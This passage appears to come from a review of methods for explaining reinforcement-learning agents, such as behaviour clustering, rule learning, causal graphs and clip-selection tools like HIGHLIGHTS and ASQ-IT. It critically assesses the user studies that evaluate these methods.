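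The distance term is meant to bring codes with similar representations together. The printed formula does the opposite, because the squared distance grows as codes become less alike. With λ = 0.4, the value used for the grid world, two codes with a squared distance of 0.1 that follow each other with frequency 0.2 in each direction have a similarity of 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48. Two codes with a squared distance of 2 that never follow each other have a similarity of 1.6, more than three times as high. A term that shrinks with distance would match the stated aim. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, so anyone who reuses the public code should check the calculation there.

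**Clustering.** Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. It forms the matrix L = D − S, where S holds the similarities and D holds each code's total similarity on the diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each code a position, placing strongly connected codes close together. K-means then sorts these positions into clusters. The largest gap between successive eigenvalues sets the number of clusters.

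**Attribution.** Finally, Rishav and colleagues train one policy on the whole dataset, which is the policy to be explained, and a separate imitation model on the segments in each cluster. To explain an action, they find the imitation model whose output is closest to the policy's. For discrete actions, closeness is the cross-entropy

−Σ_a p(a) ln p_k(a)

where p gives the policy's probabilities and p_k those of the model for cluster k. Suppose the policy gives 0.7 to moving left, 0.2 to slowing down and 0.1 to keeping its speed. A model trained on an "overtaking" cluster gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one trained on a "queueing" cluster gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cross-entropies are 0.83 and 1.43, so the method attributes the action to overtaking.

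This comparison always selects a cluster, even if none fits well. The method also applies each model to states that may be nothing like the ones it learned from. A model trained on a submarine filling up with oxygen at the surface has no sound basis for choosing an action near the seabed, but its output could still be the closest by chance. Rishav and colleagues suggest that attribution shows where the policy learned an action. Matching outputs can't establish that, but retraining without the cluster's segments could. They report "high accuracy" but give examples rather than a figure.

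### What the clusters contained

The recordings covered HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), Seaquest (a submarine arcade game) and a small MiniGrid world with lava and two goals. They came from partly trained agents that had reached up to a third of the best performance. The clusters therefore describe how those agents behaved, and the policy later trained on the recordings may behave differently.

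| Environment | Codes | Clusters | Some of the specific names | Some of the vaguer names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 10 | Jump preparation using hind legs; leaping and accelerating; falling with recovery | Initial states of sequence |
| Seaquest | 128 | 10 | Moving left; moving right; filling oxygen; firing from the same location | Exploration variety (three clusters); transition stage |
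| MiniGrid | 16 | 12 | Crossing lava; approaching or landing on goals; stuck at an obstacle or wall | Exploration around corners; continuous exploration; transition stage (two clusters) |

Some of these clusters would be useful to a developer. An agent that keeps getting stuck against a wall has a definite fault, and the cluster gives the developer moments to examine. Others do not represent behaviours in the sense used here. "Agent killed", another Seaquest cluster, is an outcome, and "Initial states of sequence" is a position in a recording, which the network might have picked out because it receives each step's position as an input. Rishav and colleagues attribute the many exploration clusters to the partly trained agents, which still explored a great deal.

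Spectral clustering also does very little grouping in MiniGrid. It divides 16 codes among 12 clusters, so at least eight clusters must consist of a single code. Most of the patterns in that environment therefore come straight from the codebook.

Rishav and colleagues don't describe how they named the clusters, and the names are not entirely reliable. HalfCheetah's cluster 1 is "running on hind legs" in the main list but running on the front legs in a figure caption. MiniGrid's cluster 5 is named "stuck at obstacle/wall", but Rishav and colleagues also cite it as an example of a cluster whose meaning is hard to verify by eye. They chose λ to make the clusters interpretable. This is reasonable for a tool for exploring recordings, but it means that the clusters' interpretability is not independent evidence that they are real. The list also doesn't show how often each cluster occurs.

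### Summaries for teams of agents

The number of possible situations multiplies when there are several agents. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Boggess, Kraus and Feng studied three robots in a simulated search and rescue mission. They described each robot's state with six yes-or-no features, such as whether it had detected the victim, and got a graph with 63 nodes and 577 transitions. That was too complex to show to people, so they kept only the most probable path from start to finish.

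The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities. If each transition has a length of −log p, the most probable path is the shortest, and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. The path here had eight nodes, which the researchers reduced to a chart with three columns. The chart shows a ground robot and an aerial robot rescuing the victim, then the two ground robots removing an obstacle, and finally the aerial robot putting out a fire.

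In a study with 116 people, participants answered on average 1.8 of two questions correctly with such charts and 0.9 with an animation. Both showed the same most probable path, so the difference comes from the presentation. That path may not be typical, however. If each of its seven transitions had a probability of 0.7, the team would follow the whole path in only 8% of episodes.

That approach assumes a central policy for the whole team. In their 2026 paper, Boggess and colleagues instead consider robots that each follow their own policy and see only nearby cells. Without a shared clock, it is often unclear which of two tasks came first. The researchers represent each episode as a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow between two tasks only if one must have preceded the other. For example, if robot 1 clears the stairs and robot 2 puts out a fire before both help the same victim, the diagram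 has arrows from the stairs and the fire to the victim, but none between the stairs and the fire. Their program builds the diagram by adding each robot's task sequence in turn and then removing any arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

For nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that the researchers had adapted from CAPS. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a diagram covers one episode, whereas the baseline shows every task sequence that any robot followed in 100 episodes. A diagram has one node for the start and one for each task, so the number of tasks determines its size. In this setting, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so showing them all would take 800 nodes.

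Boggess and colleagues point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows, though diagrams with the same number can still order the tasks differently or assign them to different robots. They suggest showing the most frequent diagram as representative, which amounts to picking an episode at random when every diagram occurs once.

In the user study, 20 participants each worked with both kinds of summary. They answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the new summaries as more complete but not significantly better in other respects. The participants saw a table of tasks and robots, a list of ordering rules and the three most frequent plans with their frequencies, rather than diagrams. The baseline highlighted each robot's most likely sequence separately, and these sequences may seldom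 occur together. The result therefore supports telling people about joint plans and their frequencies, but the study did not test whether people can read Hasse diagrams.

### Rules learned from recordings

A list of rules can be easier to check than a graph. Inductive logic programming searches for if-then rules that account for a set of examples. Veronese and colleagues describe each recorded state with terms they chose in advance. For a car at a crossing, these include whether another vehicle is close, in the same lane or already crossing. Each example contains this description, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

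They also applied the method to two warehouse robots that deliver requested shelves. One learned rule is that a robot carrying nothing moves forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north, which makes obvious sense. Another is that a robot with a requested shelf moves forward if it can see another robot to the east. That might reflect a habit of the pair or a coincidence in the recordings.

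Their main test is the activation rate. For a given action, it is

(times the agent took the action and the rules implied it) / (times the agent took the action)

In the warehouse, the rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so the rules never accounted for most of what the robots did. Picking up and putting down shelves became much more predictable during training, while the rates for movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues explain that a robot can combine turns in many ways to reach the same place, whereas picking up or putting down a shelf has a single clear purpose.

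The measure also doesn't penalize a rule for implying an action that the agent didn't take. A rule that prescribed moving forward in every state would have a perfect activation rate for that action. Also reporting the share of the rule's predictions that are correct would fix this.

Veronese and colleagues tested their rules in more ways than most researchers do. They repeated the warehouse analysis with ten random seeds. They also altered values in the rules, such as changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying the wrong shelf". The activation rate fell most when they altered terms for the robot's load or for requested shelves. When they applied rules from a warehouse with 32 shelves to recordings from one with 80, the activation rates generally fell, but the rate for loading stayed high.

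The written rules for the two robots remained very different throughout training, but the actions they implied in the same states became more alike, except for turning right. Different sets of rules can thus describe similar behaviour, so a robot's behaviour may not depend on a particular condition in its rules.

### Causal graphs

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) studies agents in strategy games, where an agent controls many units at once and a list of single actions would reveal little about its plans. Experts choose features such as the number of barracks or ranged units on each side. For every ordered pair of features, a statistical model predicts how the second will change, given the first and all the others. The program makes many estimates of the first feature's effect, each comparing the prediction for a high value of that feature with the prediction for an average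 value. It draws an arrow between the two features if at least about 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

The result is a global graph for all the recordings. A local version gives each arrow a strength in a particular state. In an example from the game MicroRTS, the local graph has negative arrows in both directions between the agent's heavy and ranged units. This loop confused one expert until the experimenter explained that it represented a trade-off, since resources used for one kind of unit are not available for the other.

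An arrow is causal only if the chosen features include everything that influences both of its ends. Even then, it may reflect the game rather than the policy. In MicroRTS, barracks produce light units, so an arrow from barracks to light units partly reflects the game's rules. Other arrows involve the opponent, which was a fixed program here. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour in the recordings, and don't claim to recover the agent's reasoning.

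They tested how well the local models predict the agent's actions, using recordings from 200 episodes. The figures are percentages of actions predicted correctly:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL does better than a plain decision tree on all but the simplest task, where the tree does better. But CausalXRL predicts with sums of many trees, so its advantage over a single tree may have nothing to do with causality. The same kind of model without the graph would have been a more informative baseline. The test also includes only states in which the graph has an arrow leading to the action. Zhang and colleagues call their recordings a "hold-out dataset for training", so it is unclear whether they kept the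 test data separate.

In an exploratory study, eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in the game. Their predictions were correct in eight out of eight cases with the local graph, and in four out of eight with a list of feature scores and access to earlier states. One published question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A participant could largely read the answer off the graph, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that they understood the agent.

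Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold for drawing an arrow. Moving from a 90% to a 95% interval removed five arrows from the global graph, and moving to 99% removed three more. Two of those three were the arrows between heavy and ranged units, which represent the trade-off that had confused the expert.

### Evidence that a pattern is real

A cluster or node deserves more confidence if it survives a change of settings, if it helps predict episodes that the program hasn't processed, and if people can recognize it without having seen the authors' interpretation. The studies provide these kinds of evidence to very different degrees:

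| Study | Stability | Prediction of new material | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso | Varied the share of states supplied | Relevant features and later actions | Feature values, fixed in advance |
| Rishav and colleagues | Varied the codebook size and λ, but chose λ for interpretability | Examples only | Names with no stated procedure |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026 | Counted how diagrams varied between episodes | No test on held-out episodes | Tasks, fixed in advance |
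| Veronese and colleagues | Ten seeds in the warehouse, altered rules | Recordings from other versions of the task | Terms, fixed in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three thresholds | Actions, with an unclear separation of the data | Features chosen by experts |

Fixing the vocabulary in advance solves the naming problem but limits what the program can find. Learned clusters don't have this limit, so the missing tests matter most for them.

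Rishav and colleagues could test whether their clusters are stable by retraining the codebook from a different random start and checking whether pairs of moments that shared a cluster still share one. To test whether a cluster helps predict actions, they could train one imitation model on segments from that cluster and another on the same number of random segments, then compare the two on new segments from the cluster. If the first model does no better, the cluster doesn't help explain the agent's actions.

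Cluster labels need to be tested with people. One group could name each cluster after watching half its clips, and a second group could then sort the remaining clips under those names. With ten equally common clusters, guessing would sort 10% of the clips correctly. None of these studies reports such a test. The three Seaquest clusters called "exploration variety" would fail it, because the second group could not tell them apart by name.

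## Experiments in which people watch selected clips

Selected clips, unlike learned clusters, have often been through tests with people, although such tests are not the norm in the field. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, note that only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey included a user study. The experiments on clips use a handful of tasks, which test different kinds of understanding:

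| Task | What participants need to do well | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two agents | Notice a difference in skill | Any idea of what either agent usually does |
| Predict an action | Generalize from the clips to a new state | Any idea of how often such states arise |
| Decide whether to take control | Judge where the agent is likely to fail | An explanation of why it fails |
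| Identify the agent's goal | Connect its actions with a reward | Awareness of habits that the reward doesn't explain |
| Rate the explanation | Nothing, since no answer is wrong | Any understanding of the agent |

Choosing between two agents is the easiest task to get right by luck, because a random guess is right half the time. Predicting an agent's actions is closer to what a driver or co-worker has to do. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learn the policy of a taxi robot that gains reward at recharge stations and loses it in mud, then predict its actions on new maps. The researchers drew the mud as yellow squares and the stations as green hexagons so that participants couldn't rely on the assumption that robots avoid mud.

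In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings of confidence or understanding reveal users' opinions of an explanation, not its practical value. They want researchers to measure what people can do with the explanation, such as debug an agent or work in a team with one, and to use standard benchmarks so that results are comparable. They would keep ratings as a complement. *XRL-Bench* (2024) uses "objective" differently, for measures that involve no people, such as fidelity, and warns that relying too much on human evaluation can favour persuasive explanations. A task with a right answer removes much of that danger, because a persuasive but misleading explanation would lower participants' scores.

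### Choosing between Pac-Man agents

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS, which keeps the clips around the widest gaps in Q-values, on three Pac-Man agents. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. Every participant judged all three pairs of agents with every kind of summary.

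In Amir and Amir's first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, the first clips of the recording and random clips. The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people chose correctly 70% of the time with random clips, for example, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean 85% with HIGHLIGHTS.

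Much of the larger ratio is due to how bad the first clips were. They were particularly misleading for the pair that should have been easiest, the agents with 200 and 2,000 games of training. Participants often called the better agent's play risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over them only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games.

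In a second experiment with 48 other people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs, with an overall odds ratio of 3.06. The diverse version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, beat random clips with a ratio of 5.15. It beat the basic version significantly only on the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games (odds ratio 4.2). People in this experiment did worse with the basic version on that pair than the earlier group had, which could have inflated the ratio, but the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the basic version's results from both experiments.

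Participants often explained their choice on the hardest pair by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. This reasoning led them to the right answer, but it would have led them to the wrong one if the summary of the stronger agent had included a death instead.

Participants' confidence didn't match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people judged the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. In the second, the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS made people more confident than the basic version did on the easiest pair of agents, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

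Participants also compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful. In the first experiment, they tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS to both alternatives, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. Its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed it escaping ghosts and then eating a power pellet to hunt them. The other two agents had fewer skills, and their poorer Q-values may also have led to worse clips.

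### When to take control

Someone supervising a self-driving car has to know when to intervene. Huang and colleagues tested this ability, which choosing the better of two agents doesn't test. They used critical states, in which a policy strongly prefers a few actions to the rest.

Their first experiment used the game Pong and 72 people in six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, and the sixth learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. One set was correct. Another included a state in which the policy took the wrong action. A third left out a critical state, which suggested that the policy would miss balls coming from above. The other two each included a state that wasn't critical. Participants then said whether they would take control in six situations, two of which were critical.

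Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced people's trust in the policy and their willingness to use it (p < 0.0001). Leaving out a critical state had no significant effect on either. People who saw a set with a missing or unnecessary state took control somewhat more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that viewers react much more to a visible mistake than to an omission they have to infer. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in similar critical states still took control unnecessarily.

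The second experiment divided 60 people into three groups and used the two trained highway policies with similar crash rates. One policy was trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000, and the less trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations. For each policy, one group saw ten critical states, another saw a one-minute recording and the third saw random states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

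People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other groups showed no such difference. People who had seen critical states also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but not significantly. This comparison is a harder test than the Pac-Man one, since the crash rates would hardly have helped anyone tell the policies apart.

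However, people who had seen critical states were also less likely than the others to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but some of the trust in the worse policy may have been misplaced. Their main analysis combined all seven critical situations, including two that only the better policy had learned to handle, so it shows that viewers were warier of the worse policy overall, but not that they knew where it would fail.

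### Adding saliency maps

A clip shows what an agent does but not which parts of the screen influence its choice. A saliency map highlights those parts. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which these maps helped people predict the decisions of image classifiers, although participants were still right only about 60% of the time. Two earlier studies asked people to predict the actions of reinforcement learning agents and found no clear advantage from the maps.

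In the journal version, Huber, Weitz and André (2021) added saliency maps to the clips. Their program starts with the network's Q-value for the chosen action and traces it back through the layers to the pixels. At each neuron, it passes all the credit to the input that contributed most. If three inputs contributed 3, 2 and 1, the first gets all of it. The resulting map has a few bright spots instead of a diffuse glow. The researchers laid these spots over the video in green.

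Huber and colleagues trained three agents on the Atari version of Pac-Man. One learned from the ordinary score, one gained reward only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw summaries of five clips, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. Some of the game's nine actions are interchangeable, and the agents had hardly explored a few of them, so the lowest Q-value was not very informative. The researchers therefore measured importance as the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

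Participants chose the better agent in each of three pairs. They also described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. Correct objects added to their score and incorrect ones reduced it.

| Average result | Random clips | Random clips and maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices out of three | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.1 | 2.13 |
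| Object score, summed over three agents | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips improved both the choice of agent (p = 0.014) and the object score (p = 0.008) when shown without maps, but significantly improved only the object score when shown with them. People who saw random clips without maps were hardly better at choosing the agent than chance, which would give an average score of 1.5. The benefit of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore extends to agents based on neural networks, and to questions about strategy as well as skill.

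The maps made no significant difference to either score. The result closest to significance was with random clips, where the maps may have helped people choose the better agent (p = 0.062). But they may also have done harm, since adding them to random clips halved the object score. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement, and their p-value of 0.965 for this comparison corresponds to about 0.07 in a test for a difference in either direction.

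The maps may also have improved the written descriptions. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.50 (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agent responded to the area around Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned the maps. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. Participants with a background in AI chose better with maps than without, but there were only 17 of them across the four groups.

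### Adding the parts of the reward

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Septon and colleagues, replaces the maps with a breakdown of the Q-values. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part of its reward and takes the action with the highest total. For a highway car that gains reward for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the rightmost lane, the total is

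Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_change(s, a) + Q_right(s, a)

A bar chart next to each selected state shows the parts. Suppose the parts for speed, changing lanes and a third reward are 9, 6 and 1 for moving left, and 8, 2 and 4 for staying in lane. The totals are 16 and 14, so the car moves left. Speed has the tallest bar, but it is only 1 higher for moving left than for staying in lane, while the part for changing lanes is 4 higher. A viewer has to compare the bars for both actions to see why the car moved left. Septon and colleagues showed the bars for every action on the highway, but only for the chosen action in Pac-Man.

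The experiments used four highway agents and three Pac-Man agents, trained with different priorities. Participants compared the parts of the reward two at a time and said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, the highway experiment had 127 participants and the Pac-Man experiment had 159. In each experiment, separate groups saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without bars.

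The bars improved accuracy in both environments, whichever selection people saw. HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but not on the highway. When people had the bars, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall in either environment. It may have helped in the hardest cases, such as a highway agent that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Answers about this agent were correct 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, and 44% with bars and random states. Without bars, the figures were 26% with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random clips, no better than guessing among three answers.

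The bars had an advantage partly because participants had to identify which rewards the agent prioritized, and the bars came close to displaying the answer. For the Pac-Man agents, Septon and colleagues had used Q-values as well as actions to determine the correct answers. They acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The groups with bars saw still images, while the others saw short videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding bars to a clip.

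People didn't seem to notice how much the bars helped them. On the highway, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in every group. In Pac-Man, satisfaction was lowest with random clips alone, but it was no higher with bars than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, even though the bars led to more correct answers.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues gave people a more demanding task. They trained four Atari Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to pick that agent's goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

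The 100 participants each answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Towers and colleagues combined 20 situations with the four goals to make 80 questions, and collected five answers to each question for every kind of explanation, or 400 answers per kind. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, after each set of four questions, how well they had understood the explanation.

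| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar episode | A video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
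| Saliency map | An image of the features that most influenced the decision | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing for every goal only when they had the video. With it, they were right most often about the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and least often about the one that ate dots (40.5%). Of the 100 answers about the dot-eater, 41 were correct and 46 mistook it for the ghost-hunter. The mistake is understandable because an agent on its way to a ghost also eats the dots in its path.

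Participants who saw the reward forecast identified the goal correctly 50.5% of the time for the agent trained to die, but only about 30% of the time for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the sign alone. The description of the next action worked well only for the agent trained to survive (46.5%). Part of this success comes from people favouring that answer, since those who saw the description chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, when an even spread would be 100. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from those the network uses.

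Participants' accuracy generally rose with their confidence only when they saw the video. With the next-action sentence, the 48 "very confident" answers were right less often than guesses would be. Participants also felt they understood this sentence almost as well as the video, although it led to far fewer correct answers. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, even though it came second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't determine whether an explanation is effective. The most accurate explanation did get the highest ratings, but the ratings would have been a bad way to choose among the other three.

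The paper lists several weaknesses. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and there were only four questions per explanation. Participants answered comprehension questions but had no later attention checks. The agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which would make those goals harder to recognize. The two most accurate explanations came from earlier work by Towers, so a comparison by an independent group would be valuable.

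### Why the results differ

These results are not directly comparable with the seemingly much better ones from 2018 because the tasks are very different. Amir and Amir's participants saw five clips of each agent and only had to tell which of two was stronger. Towers and colleagues' participants were given one explanation of one situation and had to choose among four goals, some of which lead to similar play. An accuracy of 53% is more than twice the rate of guessing among four goals, though it would be close to chance when choosing between two agents.

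The results also depend on the baseline. HIGHLIGHTS looked best when compared with first clips, which misled people. Towers and colleagues compared their explanations with guessing and with one another, but not with a random clip, so the 53% may reflect the benefit of watching any video of the agent rather than one from a similar situation.

Other differences come from the agents and their environments. The Pac-Man agents of 2018 varied widely in skill, and random clips often missed some of the best agent's abilities. Septon and colleagues suggest that HIGHLIGHTS didn't help in their highway environment because there are few distinct ways to drive there. If most stretches of driving look alike, a random clip is about as informative as a chosen one.

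Both studies that tested saliency maps found that they did little for ordinary viewers. Across the experiments, information about reward helped when it matched the question viewers were asked. Septon and colleagues' bars show the source of each reward, so a viewer can see that an agent expects most of its reward from power pills. Towers and colleagues' forecast shows when rewards will come and how large they will be, but the viewer has to work out what they are for.

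### Habits that no one was asked about

Most of these experiments used Pac-Man, Pong or a simple driving simulator, and recruited people through crowdsourcing websites. Recruiting this way is reasonable for a game whose rules anyone can learn in a few minutes, but an engineer who has worked with a policy for months may notice different things. Huber and colleagues' study included only 17 people with a background in AI, which is too few to show how large any difference is.

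These experiments also used far fewer agents than participants. Amir and Amir used three agents, as did Huber and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues' driving experiment used two policies. Recruiting more people would give a more precise estimate of how well a method works for those agents, but would reveal little about whether it works for other agents.

More importantly for recurring behaviour, the researchers mostly varied how long they trained an agent or what they rewarded, and asked participants to judge its skill or its goal. An unwanted habit may affect neither. A car that brakes needlessly near motorcycles could have a good average return and the same goal as a car that doesn't. The closest test of such a habit is Menkes and colleagues' study of the car that drove badly only in the leftmost lane.

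The agent that tried to lose a life is another partial test. Even with the video, participants identified its goal in only 45 of 100 answers. They mistook it for the ghost-hunter in 28 and thought it was trying to survive in 21. They chose from four options that included the correct goal, whereas someone inspecting a real agent has no such list and would have to suspect the behaviour without a prompt.

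A more direct experiment could use two policies with nearly equal returns, only one of which has a particular habit, such as braking needlessly in 10% of episodes. Each participant would watch clips of one policy, describe anything odd about how the car drives, and estimate how often it happens. Answers about the policy without the habit would show how often people report a pattern that isn't there. Comparing groups that see random clips with groups that see HIGHLIGHTS clips would test whether selection by importance helps people find the habit or distracts them from it.

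## Experiments with users' questions and written summaries

The viewers in these experiments could not choose which clips they saw. An engineer who suspects that a car loses control in one lane might have to watch dozens of clips before that lane appears. A system could instead let the engineer ask to see that lane, or it could describe the policy in words.

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, let a person ask a robot "When do you do X?" and get a sentence in reply. Their program looks for a combination of yes-or-no conditions that covers most of the states in which the robot takes the action, then puts it into words. For the highway car, the answer to "When do you move left?" might be "when a slow vehicle is ahead and the left lane is free". The approach works for hand-written controllers as well as learned ones, but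 Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) point out in *ASQ-IT* that questions have to fit a template and that the method needs access to the agent's code.

### From a menu to a clip

Amitai and colleagues built ASQ-IT, which answers users' questions with clips and needs only recordings of the agent. Someone who knows the task first writes a set of predicates, conditions that are either true or false in each recorded state. In the highway task, "lane-1" is true if the car is in the top lane on the screen, and "behind" is true if another car is ahead of it in the same lane. The user then picks conditions from menus for the start of the clip, the end, and the time in between.

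Say a user wants to see how the car gets from the top lane to the bottom one when it starts out stuck behind another vehicle. The user picks "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and the constraint that "behind" changes along the way. The program translates these choices into a formula:

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ FG lane-4

The formula is written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. It uses the version for finite sequences. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point", and G means "from then on". So the clip must start in lane 1 behind a car, include a moment when no car is ahead, and end in lane 4.

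Suppose a recording has seven frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True predicates | lane-2 | lane-1, behind | lane-1, behind | lane-2 | lane-3 | lane-4 | lane-4 |

The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one frame at a time and tracks which requirements the recording has met. It reads forwards until some stretch satisfies the whole formula, which happens at frame 6. Then it reads backwards until it reaches a possible starting point, frame 3. The match is frames 3 to 6, and the search resumes at frame 7. Finding matches took 0.19 seconds on average, less time than making the videos.

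The backward search stops at the first possible start it finds, so this clip leaves out frame 2, when the car was already stuck. Someone who wants to know how long the car usually waits would have to examine the recordings another way.

Amitai and colleagues first let people type their requests, but the requests were often too vague for a formal system. One example, for an agent that plays Frogger, was "The Frog can jump longer". The menus are more restrictive but still allow 30,000 different queries in the highway environment.

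### Two studies of ASQ-IT

Forty people with no background in logic took part in the first study. After about ten minutes of training, they matched queries to videos and to written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. Amitai and colleagues excluded two people who finished unusually fast. The rest beat the guessing rate of 25% on all six questions, and on four of them about 90% answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results show that people can read queries, which is easier than thinking of a useful one.

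The second study is closer to the problem of an unwanted habit. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to cause collisions. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI watched two videos of this and proposed triggers. Eight then checked their ideas with ASQ-IT, and five with 40 clips chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS. An exact answer earned 3 points, a list of guesses that included it earned 2, and a partly correct answer earned 1. The final answer had to be a single trigger.

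| Result | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Had the exact trigger among their first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched while checking | 30 | 47.2 |

The ASQ-IT group had better final scores, but chance could easily produce a difference of four in eight against one in five (p = 0.56 in an exact test). The group also started with lower scores, so it had more room to improve. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the first author's presence at every session probably influenced participants.

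Participants' behaviour during the sessions is more informative. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger at first but abandoned it for a vaguer one. They couldn't request the clips that would have shown which trigger was right, and one complained that more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help because "I need to refute". An ASQ-IT user who suspected the right trigger searched for clips of the car above another car, without specifying a lane. Most of the results were from lane 2, and the user then asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 4. Participants later requested a "not in" option, which would have made this kind of check easier.

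### What a query can't find

The trigger in that study combined two conditions already in the menus. If the car had lost control above a certain speed, no query could have isolated the cause, because the menus had no predicate for speed. Three ASQ-IT users proposed triggers that had not been introduced in the study, including speed. In the first study, people also wanted to specify the distance to other cars. A programmer could add a predicate for "closer than 10 metres", but would have to choose the threshold, as with the behaviour measure for overtaking. An earlier paper on the system, *ASQ-IT* (2023), suggested a language for more abstract requests, such as for "risky" behaviour, and the 2025 version still lists this as future work.

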